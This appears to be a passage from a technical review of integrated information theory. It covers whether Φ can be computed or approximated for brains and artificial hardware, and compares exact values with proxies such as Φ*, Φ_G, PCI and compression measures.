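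Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof, has verified both theorems, so an error in the reasoning is very unlikely. A person still has to judge whether Mayeux translated the definitions of IIT 4.0 into Lean correctly. The theorems also compare the ring only with subsets of its own units. Under the grain rule, the ring would need more integrated information than coarser descriptions of it too, and a ring built from real logic gates would need more than a description in terms of transistors.

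Opponents of proxies can point to the ring. When all its units are on, each receives input from three units that are on and stays on, so nothing ever changes. A recording of the ring is then constant, and whole-minus-sum φ, stochastic interaction, Φ*, Φ_G and Φ_R are all zero, because there is no uncertainty for the past to reduce. Albantakis and colleagues accept that a system that does nothing may have a rich experience, since their theory concerns what the units would do if someone changed their states. A researcher who favours recordings could restart the ring from many different states, but would then be intervening on the system.

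Integral rank, the product of transparency and integrity, does no better here. With the smooth version of XOR whose derivatives are 1 or −1 at every on-off state, Balduzzi's definitions give an integral rank of 0.31 for a ring of 20 units and 0.16 for a ring of 40. It falls by about half because integrity declines quickly in a long ring with only local connections, while the lower bound on Φ rises by a factor of more than 10³⁸. If the rings' Φ values differ as much as the bounds do, integral rank puts the two rings in the wrong order.

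None of this transfers to a trained network. The proof relies on every unit following the same rule, on each cut input removing exactly 1 ibit, and on each state having a single predecessor. Trained weights differ, and losing an input usually shifts a unit's response by an intermediate amount, so no simple count can replace the search through cuts. Trained networks also discard information, as ReLU units do with negative inputs, so many earlier states can lead to the same later one. For proponents of IIT, even a theorem about a trained network's equations would not apply to the chips that run it. On their view, twenty physical XOR gates wired in a ring would be candidates for consciousness, but a laptop simulating the ring would have to be analysed by its own physical circuits.

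### Estimates for other kinds of hardware

The proponents accept some shortcuts. For an artificial system, unlike a brain, the transition probabilities follow from its design, so the main obstacle is the search through states, cuts and subsets. Marshall and colleagues propose to test only the most promising cuts, or to sample states and cuts at random and report a confidence interval for φ_s. They would measure the errors on small networks with known values and extrapolate to larger ones. They argue that researchers cannot rely on Φ*, Φ_G and whole-minus-sum φ to test the theory because nobody has systematically validated these measures against φ_s.

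Sampling cuts at random may work poorly, because φ_s depends on the weakest cut rather than a typical one. If one of the 524,287 two-way splits of 20 units is much weaker than the others, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 0.2 per cent chance of including it. Sampling guided by the wiring should do better, as they suggest. Extrapolating the errors is also risky. Mayeux warns that networks whose Φ grows at very different rates can look almost the same at the sizes computers can handle, because the structures that cause rapid growth don't fit in networks that small.

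Marshall and colleagues want to apply these methods to neuromorphic computers, which imitate the parallel, event-driven organisation of nervous systems. They would program such a machine to reproduce the behaviour of a small system and compare the causal structures of the two. The machine might have almost no integrated structure, a rich one unrelated to that of the simulated system, or a rich one that resembles it. Neuromorphic machines are more likely to have a high Φ because they lack the bottlenecks of conventional computers, but for the same reason the shortcuts used for the 117-unit computer don't work on them. The machines most relevant to the theory are therefore the hardest to evaluate.

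### Does the verdict on hardware beg the question?

Computational functionalism is the thesis that performing the right computations is necessary and sufficient for consciousness. A functionalist who thinks that the four-unit system performs the right computations would think that the 117-unit computer does too, and would conclude that φ_s measures the wrong thing. Findlay and colleagues derive their result from IIT and state it as holding "according to IIT". The result proves that IIT and functionalism are incompatible, but it gives someone who rejects IIT no reason to accept its conclusion about the computer.

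Marshall and colleagues answer that functionalism is an assumption too, whereas researchers can test IIT on people and then extend it to machines. But they add that evolutionary pressure probably makes function and causal structure go together in humans. If so, successful predictions about sleep or seizures can't show which of the two matters in a computer. The unfolding argument turns this difficulty into a general objection to the theory.

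*Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) criticises IIT's conclusion about conventional hardware by imagining that artificial parts gradually replace a person's neurons. If every part does what the neuron did, the person goes on saying that nothing has changed. A proponent of IIT can agree with the person as long as the parts are physical copies wired like the originals. If a conventional computer takes over instead, IIT implies that the person's experience fades or disappears while their reports stay the same. Proponents accept this consequence, but many functionalists consider it a good reason to reject the theory.

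Some functionalists accept part of IIT's criticism. In the preprint *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, Kanai and Ma (2026) agree that matching inputs and outputs is not enough for consciousness, since a large enough lookup table could do that. They also require a system to have the same internal organisation, so that its inner states respond to interventions in the same way. Those states must be real causal divisions in the machine, not just labels an observer attaches. If consciousness depends only on this organisation, any system that has it is conscious, including a simulation. They do not claim that present digital systems qualify. They conclude that anyone who denies consciousness to a simulation must identify the relevant structure it lacks.

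IIT does identify one, namely an irreducible whole made of physical units. The disagreement is about whether that structure is relevant. In the 117-unit computer, intervening on the four data units has the same consequences as in the original system, but intervening on the multiplexer has no counterpart, because the original has no multiplexer. Kanai and Ma leave it to a theory of consciousness to determine which interventions count, so their criterion alone doesn't settle whether this computer passes. I think asking which interventions count is more useful than asking whether a simulation is real, because each side then has to say which parts of the machine matter and why.

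Balduzzi rejects IIT's claim that feed-forward networks have zero integrated information, but he agrees that hardware matters, since his hypothesis concerns physical interactions. He conjectures that stored memory and tiled computation fragment those interactions. Tiling means dividing a large matrix multiplication into small blocks, computing them separately and combining the results. All the inputs to a layer act on an output together in a network's equations, but in a data centre separate circuits may handle them in batches. The intermediate results stay in memory, where they affect nothing until a circuit reads them. Balduzzi contrasts this kind of storage with memory in brains, which he describes as duration, the persistence of the past into the present.

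His conjecture raises a similar worry about data centres without relying on φ_s or exclusion. It also affects his own measures, because most of his examples use idealised networks whose units are artificial neurons. He chooses the grain to suit the phenomenon he is studying, whereas IIT selects it by comparing candidate grains. A Jacobian of the hardware would need entries for memory cells and arithmetic circuits over many clock cycles, and its integral rank could differ greatly from the one computed from the network's equations.

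## The case that no approximation of Φ exists yet

In an April 2026 preprint, Barrett and colleagues argue that Φ is not well defined for real physical systems, that nobody has computed it on one, and that everything researchers have computed from data is a proxy. They dispute the assumption, made by researchers who want to compute φ_s and Φ on the hardware itself, that the hardware has a definite value of each. Barrett, Seth, Mediano and Rosas developed several of the practical measures, and their only request in the preprint is that people call these measures proxies.

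### What an approximation requires

Barrett and colleagues illustrate the difference between an approximation and a proxy with transfer entropy, which measures how much one signal's past helps to predict another signal. For two stationary signals, it has a definite value, and estimates converge on that value as the recordings get longer. If the signals come from electrodes on the scalp, a researcher may also use the estimate to judge how much information flows between two regions of cortex. For that purpose it is only a proxy, because no formula connects the electrode signals to what the neurons pass on, and a longer recording doesn't make it a more accurate measure of that flow.

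Anyone who claims to approximate Φ has to show that Φ has a definite value for the system, that the calculation starts from the same kind of information as Φ does, and that the error shrinks with more data or computing time. A method can easily meet the last condition for a quantity other than Φ. *Efficient Algorithms for Searching the Minimum Information Partition in Integrated Information Theory* concludes that its search method makes it practical to measure Φ in large systems. The method found the weakest cut almost perfectly for stochastic interaction and Φ_G, so it approximates those two proxies well, but this doesn't show how close either proxy is to the Φ of the theory.

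### Why Φ has no definite value for most physical systems

In 2019, Barrett and Mediano asked whether there is a Φ to calculate under IIT 3.0, then the current version of the theory. They set aside the question of how much computation it would take.

IIT 3.0 calculates Φ using the earth mover's distance, which depends on how far apart two states are. For on-off units, IIT 3.0 counts the units that differ. Graded units have no equally obvious rule. If one unit differs by 3 and another by 4, the distance between the two states could be 7 (the sum), 5 (the straight-line distance) or 4 (the larger difference). The theory's axioms don't determine which to use, and Φ depends on the choice.

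Continuous states pose a different problem, because a quantity without firm limits, such as the voltage across a neuron's membrane, cannot have all its values weighted equally. A researcher could divide the voltage into a finite number of levels, but would then need a principled way to choose them and a proof that Φ does not grow without limit as the levels get finer.

The most serious difficulty is memory. The calculation needs the probability of each next state given the present state alone, which only a Markovian system provides. In a non-Markovian system, the next state also depends on earlier ones, so the present state does not fix the probabilities. Barrett and Mediano give the example of a number that goes up or down by 1 at random at every step, and a unit that is on whenever the number is above some threshold. If the unit is on and the number is just above the threshold, the chance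 that the unit stays on at the next step is one half. If the number is any higher, the unit is certain to stay on. The overall probability therefore depends on where the number is likely to be, and weighting all its possible values equally does not work because it has no upper limit. With ten possible values above the threshold, equal weights would give a probability of 0.95, and with a thousand, 0.9995. In the limit the unit would never switch off, although a random walk of this kind is certain to cross the threshold eventually.

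Barrett and Mediano argue that if the state includes the past and all possible histories are weighted equally, the probabilities need not converge as the histories get longer. This problem can arise if the system is non-ergodic, meaning that its long-run statistics never settle. Barrett and colleagues also reject Kleiner and Tull's 2021 suggestion that working with whole future trajectories might help, because making a cut requires knowing how one part evolves when nothing is known about the other part's state, and a system with memory does not determine this.

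IIT compares all grains and selects the one with the highest value, so a single grain with memory leaves the maximum undefined. Brain activity has memory at many grains, from scalp recordings down to the currents through single ion channels.

Barrett and Mediano treat the time step only as part of the grain, but continuous time raises further problems. Suppose that two on-off units each copy the other at random moments, once per second on average, and both are now on. With a time step of one second, cutting them apart removes 0.70 ibits on the effect side under the IIT 4.0 formula. With a step of 10 milliseconds it removes 0.014, and with 1 millisecond 0.0014, because the units hardly have time to affect each other. The value therefore goes to zero as the description gets more precise. Long steps violate the assumption that the units' next states are independent given the present one. If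 one unit is on and the other off, they can never swap states, because once they agree they stay that way. Yet treating them as independent over one second gives a swap a probability of 19 per cent.

### What IIT 4.0 repairs

IIT 4.0 no longer depends on the distance between states, because its formula compares the probability of one particular state before and after a cut. Albantakis and colleagues also say that their measure of intrinsic information is the only one consistent with the theory's postulates, which would answer the complaint that the formula is arbitrary.

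That answer has since weakened. *Intrinsic Cause–Effect Power* redefines intrinsic information as the smaller of two quantities and uses the new measure in φ_s. One quantity measures the range of alternatives a system gives itself, and the other measures how sharply it selects among them. Even if only one formula satisfies a given set of mathematical conditions, those conditions are a translation of the postulates, and the proponents have now revised their translation. Barrett and colleagues say that any repaired algorithm would still need a proof that no other is consistent with the axioms.

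*Intrinsic units* handles continuous states by requiring every unit, fine or coarse, to have exactly two states. It argues that a unit with three would need some internal mechanism to tell them apart, so it could not be the finest unit. It also argues that if units could have any number of states, one unit could contain any amount of hidden causal power. Under the IIT 4.0 formula, two on-off units that copy each other perfectly have a φ_s of 2 ibits, but if each had 1,024 levels, φ_s would be 20 ibits. The two-state rule prevents this, but it doesn't specify how to turn a voltage into on-off units, except that the right way is whichever gives the highest φ_s.

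Marshall and colleagues also partly address the problem of memory. They start from a complete table of transition probabilities for the finest units, and build every coarse unit from the states of fine ones over a run of updates. A coarse unit with memory need not prevent the calculation, because the fine units contain whatever information it retains. But this works only if a finest level exists, with on-off units, discrete updates and no memory of its own. Nobody knows of such a level in a brain, and the random walk shows that memorylessness alone is not enough if the number of states is infinite.

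### Ties

The 2014 definition of Φ may not give a single value, even for a small discrete system that meets every assumption. Hanson and Walker (2023) accept the axioms and mathematics of IIT 3.0 and follow them literally in *On the non-uniqueness problem in integrated information theory*.

Several sets of units can tie for a mechanism's most irreducible cause. The tied sets have the same score but different probability distributions, and a later step in calculating Φ uses the distributions. Hanson and Walker's simplest case is an AND gate and an OR gate connected to each other, both off. The AND gate's cause could be its own past state, the OR gate's past state or both together, and each option scores 1/6. If the rest of the structure is ignored, the AND gate contributes 5/72 to Φ when its own past and future are chosen and 5/36, twice as much, when the joint past and future are chosen.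 Following every option through the whole calculation gives 83 values of Φ for this two-gate system, including zero. PyPhi reports one of them, 0.09.

Hanson and Walker then recalculated Φ for ten published systems of two to five units. Only one, a pair of units that copy each other, had a unique value. A three-unit model of the cell cycle in yeast had 244 possible values between 0 and 0.83, and the original paper had reported only one of them, 0.09. For three of the ten systems, both zero and positive values were possible, so the theory did not determine whether those systems were integrated at all.

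Other researchers had proposed choosing the largest or smallest tied set, adding the tied values, or discarding the tied sets. Hanson and Walker found that tied sets can be the same size, so rules based on size can't always pick one. Adding the values loses the shape of the distributions, which IIT uses to describe what an experience is like. Discarding the tied sets gives zero for systems that are clearly integrated, such as the two gates.

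They also argue that ties become more common as systems grow, but this part of the paper contains counting errors. They consider distributions made of n equal units of probability spread over n states, and claim that there are at most n² of them. For n = 3 there are ten, not nine, and for n = 8 there are 6,435, not 64. Since each score compares two distributions, they conclude that there are at most n² × n², or n⁴, different scores, and they compare that number with n! candidate sets. But a system of on-off units with n joint states has only n − 1 non-empty subsets. How often ties occur in large systems therefore remains open. Ties come from symmetry, so a trained network, whose weights all differ, should have few exact ones.

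Near-ties would still matter for approximation. If two sets have almost the same score, a small error in the transition probabilities can change which one the calculation selects, and Φ then jumps by a finite amount. As measurements become more accurate, the calculated Φ may not settle until the error is smaller than the gap between the two scores, and that gap is not known beforehand.

Hanson and Walker's counts apply only to IIT 3.0. In IIT 4.0, Φ is a sum of scores, so tied options add the same amount directly. But the choice between them can change which distinctions overlap, and therefore the relations, which make up most of Φ in larger examples. Albantakis and colleagues discard causes and effects that disagree with the state of the whole, which breaks some ties, and their principle that what exists is what exists the most suggests a rule for others. For whole systems, a tie disqualifies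 the candidates, so if two overlapping pairs of units share first place, neither is a complex.

### Has anyone computed Φ on a brain?

Several studies have run the exact algorithm on recordings, which appears to contradict Barrett and colleagues. Onoda (2026), in *Collapse of local circuit integrated information Φ during NREM sleep*, used spikes from the visual cortex of 19 mice and the frontal cortex of 11 rats. He divided the neurons in each recording into four groups and counted a group as on in a time window if any of its neurons fired. He then counted the transitions between the 16 joint states and computed Φ from the resulting table with PyPhi.

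The software computes Φ for that table, which models dozens of neurons as four units. The table's entries are observed frequencies rather than the results of interventions, so input from the rest of the brain could account for an apparent influence between two groups.

The result also depended on the time window. In the rats' frontal cortex, windows of 200 to 300 milliseconds gave a lower Φ in non-REM sleep than in waking, as IIT predicts, but windows shorter than 100 milliseconds gave a higher Φ. IIT's rule is to use the grain with the highest φ_s. Onoda instead looked for the window with the highest Φ, which was about 100 milliseconds in non-REM sleep and 260 in REM sleep. His comparison of the three states used windows around 260 milliseconds. The prediction might still hold after a search over all grains, but nobody has done such a search for any real system, and according to Barrett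 and colleagues, nobody has investigated how to do one.

### Where each kind of proxy falls short

Every proxy fails for a brain because a brain has no definite Φ to approximate. A small network of on-off units has a definite Φ, except when there are ties, but the proxies fail there for different reasons.

Statistics of recorded activity use the wrong input for approximating Φ, the states a system visits. More data only brings them closer to their own long-run values, which can differ from Φ. For Mayeux's ring of XOR units with every unit on, these statistics stay at zero however long the recording, while φ_s is at least 4 ibits.

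The same conditions apply to measures based on the Jacobian, which Barrett and colleagues do not discuss. These measures start from better input, since a network's equations contain everything needed to work out what an intervention would do. But the Jacobian uses only the response to tiny changes around one state. It is also already exact, so more computation cannot improve it. Integral rank, for example, is zero for two units that copy each other, and computing it more precisely will not bring it closer to 2 ibits. A method that added larger and larger changes might approach φ_s, but nobody has constructed one and proved that it converges.

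The perturbational complexity index (PCI) uses data closest to what Φ requires, because it involves an intervention. A magnetic pulse stimulates the cortex, electrodes record the response, and the index measures how diverse the response is. Barrett and colleagues call it the most successful proxy so far, and doctors use it to assess brain-injured patients. But Φ requires setting every unit to every possible state, which is very different from a pulse at one site, and repeating the pulse improves the estimate of PCI, not of Φ. Small demonstrations in networks of logic gates have related the index to an earlier version of Φ, but Barrett and colleagues see no way to extend the link to a realistic whole-brain model, because such a model would have memory.

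They also point out that these measures address at most two of the theory's six axioms, information and integration. Such a proxy has no counterpart to exclusion, for example, so it cannot show that the recorded region is a system in its own right.

### An idealised model as the target

Proponents of IIT can reply that no science works with complete descriptions. Astronomers treat planets as points, and epidemiologists divide a population into a few groups. Albantakis and colleagues acknowledge that a practical causal model "will be neither complete nor atomic", but say it will capture the features that matter for the question. A discrete model without memory has a definite φ_s, so a shortcut can be tested against it. Sevenius Nilsen, Juel and Marshall (2019), in *Evaluating Approximations and Heuristic Measures of Integrated Information*, do this with networks small enough to compute the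 exact Φ of IIT 3.0. Zaeemzadeh and Tononi, in *Upper bounds for integrated information* (2024), present their bounds as a step towards approximate calculation for systems too large to compute exactly.

This reply partly succeeds, because it gives "approximation" a clear meaning if researchers say which model they are approximating. It is more convincing for computers than for brains, because the standard assumptions nearly hold for a digital circuit whose registers update on a clock. At that level of description, the circuit is made of on-off units that update in discrete time steps, and it has no memory beyond its present state.

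Weighting all states equally is harder to justify for an artificial network described by its activations. It is possible, because a 16-bit floating-point number has finitely many values, but those values are concentrated near zero. An activation lies between −1 and 1 about 48 per cent of the time if all finite bit patterns are equally likely, but only about 0.0015 per cent of the time if all magnitudes in the same range are. The two weightings would give very different chance levels, and so different results for everything computed from them. Treating each bit as a unit, in line with IIT's two-state rule, would avoid the choice, but the units would no longer be artificial neurons.

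Approximating Φ differs from approximation in other sciences in what happens when a model is refined. A weather forecaster who keeps halving the time step expects the forecast to change less each time, and once it settles, the forecaster can conclude that the coarser model was good enough. For the two units that copy each other at random moments, halving the step roughly halves the value once the step is short, so the value approaches zero. IIT gives no reason to expect convergence to a useful answer here, because it compares the finer and coarser descriptions and selects whichever has the higher φ_s. Researchers can therefore legitimately approximate the φ_s of an idealised model, but to say anything about the φ_s of the physical system, they also have to show that no other grain has a higher φ_s, which refinement alone cannot show.

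### Weak and strong IIT

How much this matters depends on what a researcher wants from a proxy. In 2022, Mediano and colleagues distinguished two versions of the theory. According to strong IIT, an experience in any physical system is identical to the structure the algorithm describes. Under weak IIT, researchers look for measures of information and integration that help explain differences in consciousness in particular experimental settings, without claiming that experience is identical to what they measure.

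Under strong IIT, the size of a proxy's error relative to Φ is crucial. Without a limit on that error, a fall in the proxy during anaesthesia does not show whether Φ fell, stayed the same or rose, and a proxy that failed to fall would not refute the theory. Barrett and colleagues note that the PCI results are equally compatible with weak IIT, and arguably with global workspace theory, which attributes consciousness to the broadcasting of information across the brain.

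Under weak IIT, a proxy doesn't need to approximate Φ. It is studied in its own right, and it succeeds if it reliably tracks and helps to explain something about consciousness. *When Wholes Resist Decomposition* claims no more than this for its measure, which is computed from the spectrum of a graph. It calls the measure a scalable statistic inspired by IIT and says that nobody has validated it as an approximation of exact Φ. However, results under weak IIT hold only where someone has established the correlation between the proxy and consciousness. Weak IIT therefore doesn't justify applying a threshold from human patients to a language model, although strong IIT would if anyone could compute its quantities.

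*Separating weak integrated information theory into inspired and aspirational approaches* objects that weak IIT chooses information and integration arbitrarily. Past empirical success is the only reason to keep these two ideas while dropping the requirement that the information exist for the system itself. Without that requirement, "information" returns to its ordinary sense of an encoded message, which raises the question of who reads it. Defenders of weak IIT could accept this objection, since empirical success is their stated criterion. But the theory's axioms then give little support to a proxy under weak IIT.

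### A theory of continuous fields

Barrett and colleagues would prefer to change the quantity being approximated. Since 2014, Barrett has proposed rewriting IIT for continuous fields, which physicists use in their most successful fundamental theories. He suggests the electromagnetic field because it can form complex configurations and brains produce them. Neurons would still be essential, but their role would be to shape the field. A formula for the information intrinsic to a field configuration would use only the present configuration. It would need no grain, time step or probabilities of past or future states, so the problems of continuous states and memory would not arise.

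No such formula exists. Barrett and Mediano concede that it would still have to define where one system ends and another begins, and that this again requires a non-arbitrary measure of how much two configurations differ. They also mention a less drastic option based on Kolmogorov–Sinai entropy, a standard measure of how unpredictable a system is. This entropy is defined as the limit of ever finer descriptions and is known to exist for every ergodic system, so having infinitely many grains does not by itself make comparing them impossible.

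A field theory would also give up much of what makes IIT distinctive. IIT assigns feed-forward systems zero Φ based on what would happen after an intervention, and a snapshot of a field does not by itself show which parts could affect which. Barrett and Mediano answer that complex mechanisms would still be needed to produce complex configurations. Marshall and colleagues reject the idea that the table of transition probabilities describes some underlying physical stuff such as a field, because they think there is nothing to a physical system beyond its causal powers.

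Barrett and colleagues expect a field theory to suggest better proxies, since the signals in brain recordings are continuous. Such a theory might also make approximation possible. Voltages at the scalp are samples of the electromagnetic field, so if the target were a smooth function of that field, more electrodes placed closer together could make the estimate more accurate. Measures computed on artificial networks would not benefit, because the relevant field would be the one inside the chips, and neither the activations of a language model nor the Jacobian of its equations describes that field.

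## Whether the proxies agree with one another and with the exact quantity

Researchers can check a proxy against the exact Φ in small networks of on-off units, but for continuous signals they can only compare the proxies with one another. They have made both comparisons, though not often.

### Six measures on the same eight units

Mediano, Seth and Barrett simulated networks of eight units in which each unit's next value is a weighted sum of the current values plus Gaussian noise. They computed six measures: whole-minus-sum φ, stochastic interaction, Φ*, Φ_G, integrated synergy (ψ) and causal density. Integrated synergy is the information that the whole system's past gives about its present, minus the most that any one part's past gives. Causal density is the average amount that one part's past adds to the prediction of another part. All six measures used the 35 cuts that divide the eight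 units into two groups of four, so the search for a cut could not cause disagreement.

The comparison used dynamical complexity as its standard and did not compute the Φ of any version of IIT. By this standard, a good measure should rise as coupling gets stronger, because the system then behaves more as a whole, and fall as the units' noise becomes more correlated, because the units then differ less. In a two-unit system, ψ, Φ* and causal density meet both conditions. However, whether a measure rises or falls with noise correlation can depend on the wiring. In an eight-unit network tuned for high whole-minus-sum φ, ψ rises slightly with noise correlation. In random networks, averaged over 50 networks per setting, ψ falls but Φ* rises.

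Mediano and colleagues also plotted each measure against the average correlation between units in a large sample of random networks. A measure of complexity should peak at intermediate correlation, between the extremes where units are independent and where they all do the same thing. Four of the six measures did, while whole-minus-sum φ mostly fell as correlation increased and stochastic interaction mostly rose. Based on all the tests, they recommend ψ, Φ* and causal density for further development, but no two of the six measures agreed in every analysis.

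They then ranked six architectures with independent noise. Two came from earlier searches for networks with high whole-minus-sum φ. One of these networks has weighted connections, and the other has connections that are either present or absent ("binary" in the table).

| Measures | Ranking, highest first |
|---|---|
| Φ_G, ψ | one-way ring, weighted, two-way ring, small-world, binary, fully connected |
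| Whole-minus-sum φ, Φ* | one-way ring, weighted, binary, small-world, two-way ring, fully connected |
| Stochastic interaction, causal density | weighted, one-way ring, binary, two-way ring, small-world, fully connected |

The paper's text counts causal density among the measures that put the one-way ring first, but its table of rankings does not.

Much of the similarity between the rankings comes from how the networks were scaled. Each network's weights were adjusted so that its most persistent pattern of activity kept 90 per cent of its size from one step to the next. In the one-way ring, this gives each of the eight connections a weight of 0.9, and the total information that the past carries about the present is a calculated 9.6 bits. In the fully connected network, the same scaling gives each of the 56 connections a weight of 0.13, and the total is only 1.3 bits. Neither Φ* nor Φ_G can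 exceed the total information, and both are 2.4 bits for the ring, so the ring must rank above the fully connected network on both measures. Ranking the networks by total information, which involves no cut, gives the same order as Φ_G and ψ. When the scaling factor is 0.5 instead of 0.9, the two optimised networks have the highest whole-minus-sum φ.

### Shortcuts that keep the definition

*Evaluating Approximations and Heuristic Measures of Integrated Information*, by Sevenius Nilsen, Juel and Marshall, compares the exact Φ of IIT 3.0 with approximations, which keep the theory's definition but skip part of the calculation, and with heuristics, which compute a different quantity that is easier to obtain.

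The test set was 2,032 random networks: 131 with three on-off units, 675 with four, 866 with five and 360 with six. Connections had a weight of −1, 0 or 1, and a unit switched on if its weighted inputs added up to at least 1. The updates involved no chance, so the wiring determined the whole transition table. PyPhi computed the exact Φ for about 61,000 states.

Two shortcuts correlated almost perfectly with Φ, at 0.999. One is to evaluate only the cuts that separate a single unit from the rest. The other is to check only the existing mechanisms, on the assumption that a cut never creates new ones. Two more shortcuts estimate which units form the complex. Taking the whole network as the complex gave a correlation of 0.94 with Φ. First removing units that lack inputs or outputs, or that can never change, raised this to 0.96.

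Under IIT 3.0, the single-unit shortcut can overestimate the exact value but never underestimate it, because it looks for the smallest loss and may miss the cut that produces it. The fitted values were about 2 per cent too high. Under IIT 4.0's rule for choosing the cut, the shortcut can also underestimate, and it gives far too low a value in Marshall and colleagues' ring of four units. The correlation of 0.999 is therefore weak evidence that the shortcut would work well for φ_s.

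The shortcuts also save too little time. Sevenius Nilsen and colleagues report that the exact calculation takes time proportional to n × 53ⁿ for n units, so even a method a thousand times faster could handle fewer than two extra units in the same time. Trying only single-unit cuts greatly shortens the search at the level of the whole system, but it does not shorten the separate searches for each mechanism's minimum partition, and the number of those searches still grows exponentially. All these shortcuts also need the full transition table.

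Another way to save time is to compute Φ for only some states and use the result to estimate the network's highest Φ in any state. The estimate's correlation with that maximum was 0.69 with one randomly chosen state, 0.86 with five and 0.89 with 15.

Shortcuts reduce computation much more when the quantity being approximated is a proxy. For linear systems, Tegmark sets the weakest weights to zero, raising the threshold until the largest connected group contains only about half the units. He then divides the system between that group and the remaining units. A computer can check connectivity quickly even in large networks. If the measure should be zero when influence runs only one way, he counts two units as connected only if each can reach the other.

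### Heuristics that replace the definition

Most heuristics give one value per network instead of one per state, so Sevenius Nilsen and colleagues compared them with each network's highest Φ across its states. They used rank correlation, which is 1 if two quantities put the networks in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

| Heuristic | Computed from | Rank correlation with highest Φ |
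|---|---|---|
| Φ of IIT 2.0 | transition table | 0.84 |
| The same, with effects as well as causes | transition table | 0.83 |
| Number of states the network can reach | transition table | 0.83 |
| Φ* | time series | 0.82 |
| Number of distinct patterns (Lempel-Ziv) | time series | 0.72 |
| Total variance of the units | transition table | 0.72 |
| Entropy of the visited states | time series | 0.71 |
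| Stochastic interaction | time series | 0.54 |
| Mutual information, from IIT 1.0 | time series | 0.31 |

The time series were much better than any brain recording. The simulation put each network into every possible state in turn and let it run, so the data covered all the transitions. Without these resets, a network would often have settled into a fixed state or a short cycle, and the heuristics would have had few distinct transitions to use.

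Most of the networks were also easy cases, with a highest Φ of either 0, meaning they were fully reducible, or exactly 1, which usually meant a simple one-way loop. Without these two groups, the correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.70 for Φ*, from 0.83 to 0.70 for the number of reachable states and from 0.72 to 0.62 for the Lempel-Ziv measure. The correlations for the shortcuts barely changed.

For most heuristics, networks with a low score had a low Φ, but those with a high score could have almost any Φ. One group of networks had a high Φ* and a low Φ. Sevenius Nilsen and colleagues suggest that this is partly because Φ*, unlike Φ, counts one-way influence. They conclude that Φ*, the number of reachable states and, to a lesser degree, the Lempel-Ziv measure could be useful for comparing groups of networks but are unreliable for single networks.

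The exact Φ of IIT 2.0 has a rank correlation of only 0.62 with that of IIT 3.0 when the two are compared state by state (first row of the table). A proxy that descends from IIT 2.0 could therefore estimate the older Φ perfectly and still often give the wrong order under IIT 3.0.

### A measure based on compression

Virmani and Nagaraj (2016), in *A Compression-Complexity Measure of Integrated Information*, propose a heuristic that involves intervention. They feed one unit a random sequence of 200 zeros and ones, then a constant sequence, and measure how much harder the other units' outputs are to compress when the input is random. They add up the differences, repeat the procedure for every unit and keep the largest total. One version measures compressibility by counting the rounds an algorithm needs to make a sequence constant when it replaces the most frequent pair of symbols in each round.

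They compared this measure with the exact Φ of IIT 3.0, averaged over all states, for every combination of AND, OR and XOR gates in fully connected networks of three, four and five units. The ten three-unit networks have the same order under both measures. The rank correlation, calculated from their published tables, is 0.85 for the 15 four-unit networks and 0.77 for the 21 five-unit networks.

At five units, the network of four AND gates and one XOR gate has the second-highest mean Φ, 0.99, but ranks seventeenth by compression. Leaving this network out would raise the correlation from 0.77 to 0.93. Compression also barely separates the networks at the top of the list. Five XOR gates have a mean Φ of 7.03, about eight times that of four XOR gates with one AND or OR gate, but their compression score is 1.206, compared with 1.204 for the others.

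An even simpler proxy, the number of XOR gates in each network, does better, with a rank correlation with mean Φ of 0.95 for four units and 0.89 for five. Virmani and Nagaraj noticed this pattern and explained it by the higher entropy of an XOR gate's output. A proxy can evidently correlate well with Φ by tracking one obvious feature of the test networks, and the correlation would disappear in a set of networks that did not differ in that feature.

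They also consider it an advantage that their measure hardly depends on the network's current state. Under IIT this is a disadvantage, because Φ is defined for a system in a particular state. In their example of an OR, an AND and an XOR gate, Φ ranges from 0.25 to 1.92 depending on which units are on.

### Comparisons with IIT 4.0

The work so far concerns IIT 3.0. A few recent preprints compute the quantities of IIT 4.0 exactly and set them beside simpler measures.

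Langer, van Oostrum and Ay (2024), in *Integrated Information in the Active Inference Framework*, trained simulated agents to steer around a track without touching the walls. Each agent has an internal model of its surroundings made of two, three or four on-off units. The model specifies the transition probabilities, so there is no need to estimate them from a recording. For 1,000 agents of each size, they computed the Φ of IIT 3.0, both Φ and φ_s of IIT 4.0, and two simpler quantities, Φ_T and multi-information. Φ_T measures how much the other units' past improves the prediction of each unit, summed over all units. Multi-information measures the total statistical dependence among everything in the model, including observations and actions.

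Φ in IIT 4.0 correlated with φ_s and with the older Φ, and more weakly with the two simple quantities, Φ_T and multi-information. Langer and colleagues consider even a weak correlation surprising, given how different the formulas are. But the simple and exact measures led to different conclusions on the study's question of whether agents that predict their observations better have more integrated information. With four units, Φ_T and multi-information were strongly related to better prediction. For the exact measures, the state-by-state correlations with prediction error were around zero for φ_s, between 0 and −0.2 for Φ in IIT 4.0, and between 0 and −0.3 for Φ in IIT 3.0. A researcher who used Φ_T as a proxy for φ_s would therefore have reported a relationship with prediction that is nearly absent for φ_s.

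Other measures disagree systematically with IIT 4.0. *Quantifying Spacetime Integration across a Partition with Synergy* (2026) compares φ_s with a measure of synergy, the information that parts provide only in combination. Two units that copy each other have a higher φ_s than an AND gate paired with an XOR gate, and an AND gate paired with an OR gate has a φ_s of zero. The copying pair has less synergy than either of the other pairs. In a series of three-unit networks of increasing complexity, synergy rises while φ_s falls, and four-unit networks show the same pattern.

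If each gate receives input from both units, φ_s is zero for the AND-OR pair because one connection can be cut without loss in every state the pair can reach. When both gates are on, the OR gate will stay on whatever the AND gate does, so the connection from the AND gate to the OR gate can be cut. In every other reachable state, the AND gate is off and will stay off whatever the OR gate does, so the reverse connection can be cut. *Quantifying Spacetime Integration across a Partition with Synergy* counts the disagreement against φ_s, arguing that irreducibility should go together with complexity. A defender of IIT could answer that the copying pair depends on both of its connections and the AND-OR pair does not. Whichever view is right, synergy would be a poor proxy for φ_s in these networks because it ranks them in the opposite order.

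*System-level nonequivalence between integrated information and expected free energy* (2026) gives an example in which φ_s differs between two networks but a whole class of possible proxies does not. In both networks, each unit copies exactly one other unit, with some noise. One network joins all its units in a single ring, while the other splits them into separate rings and therefore has no integration as a whole. When all the units are on, both networks give the same prediction for the next step, because every unit copies a unit that is on. Any proxy computed only from that prediction therefore has the same value for both.

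### From a handful of units to millions

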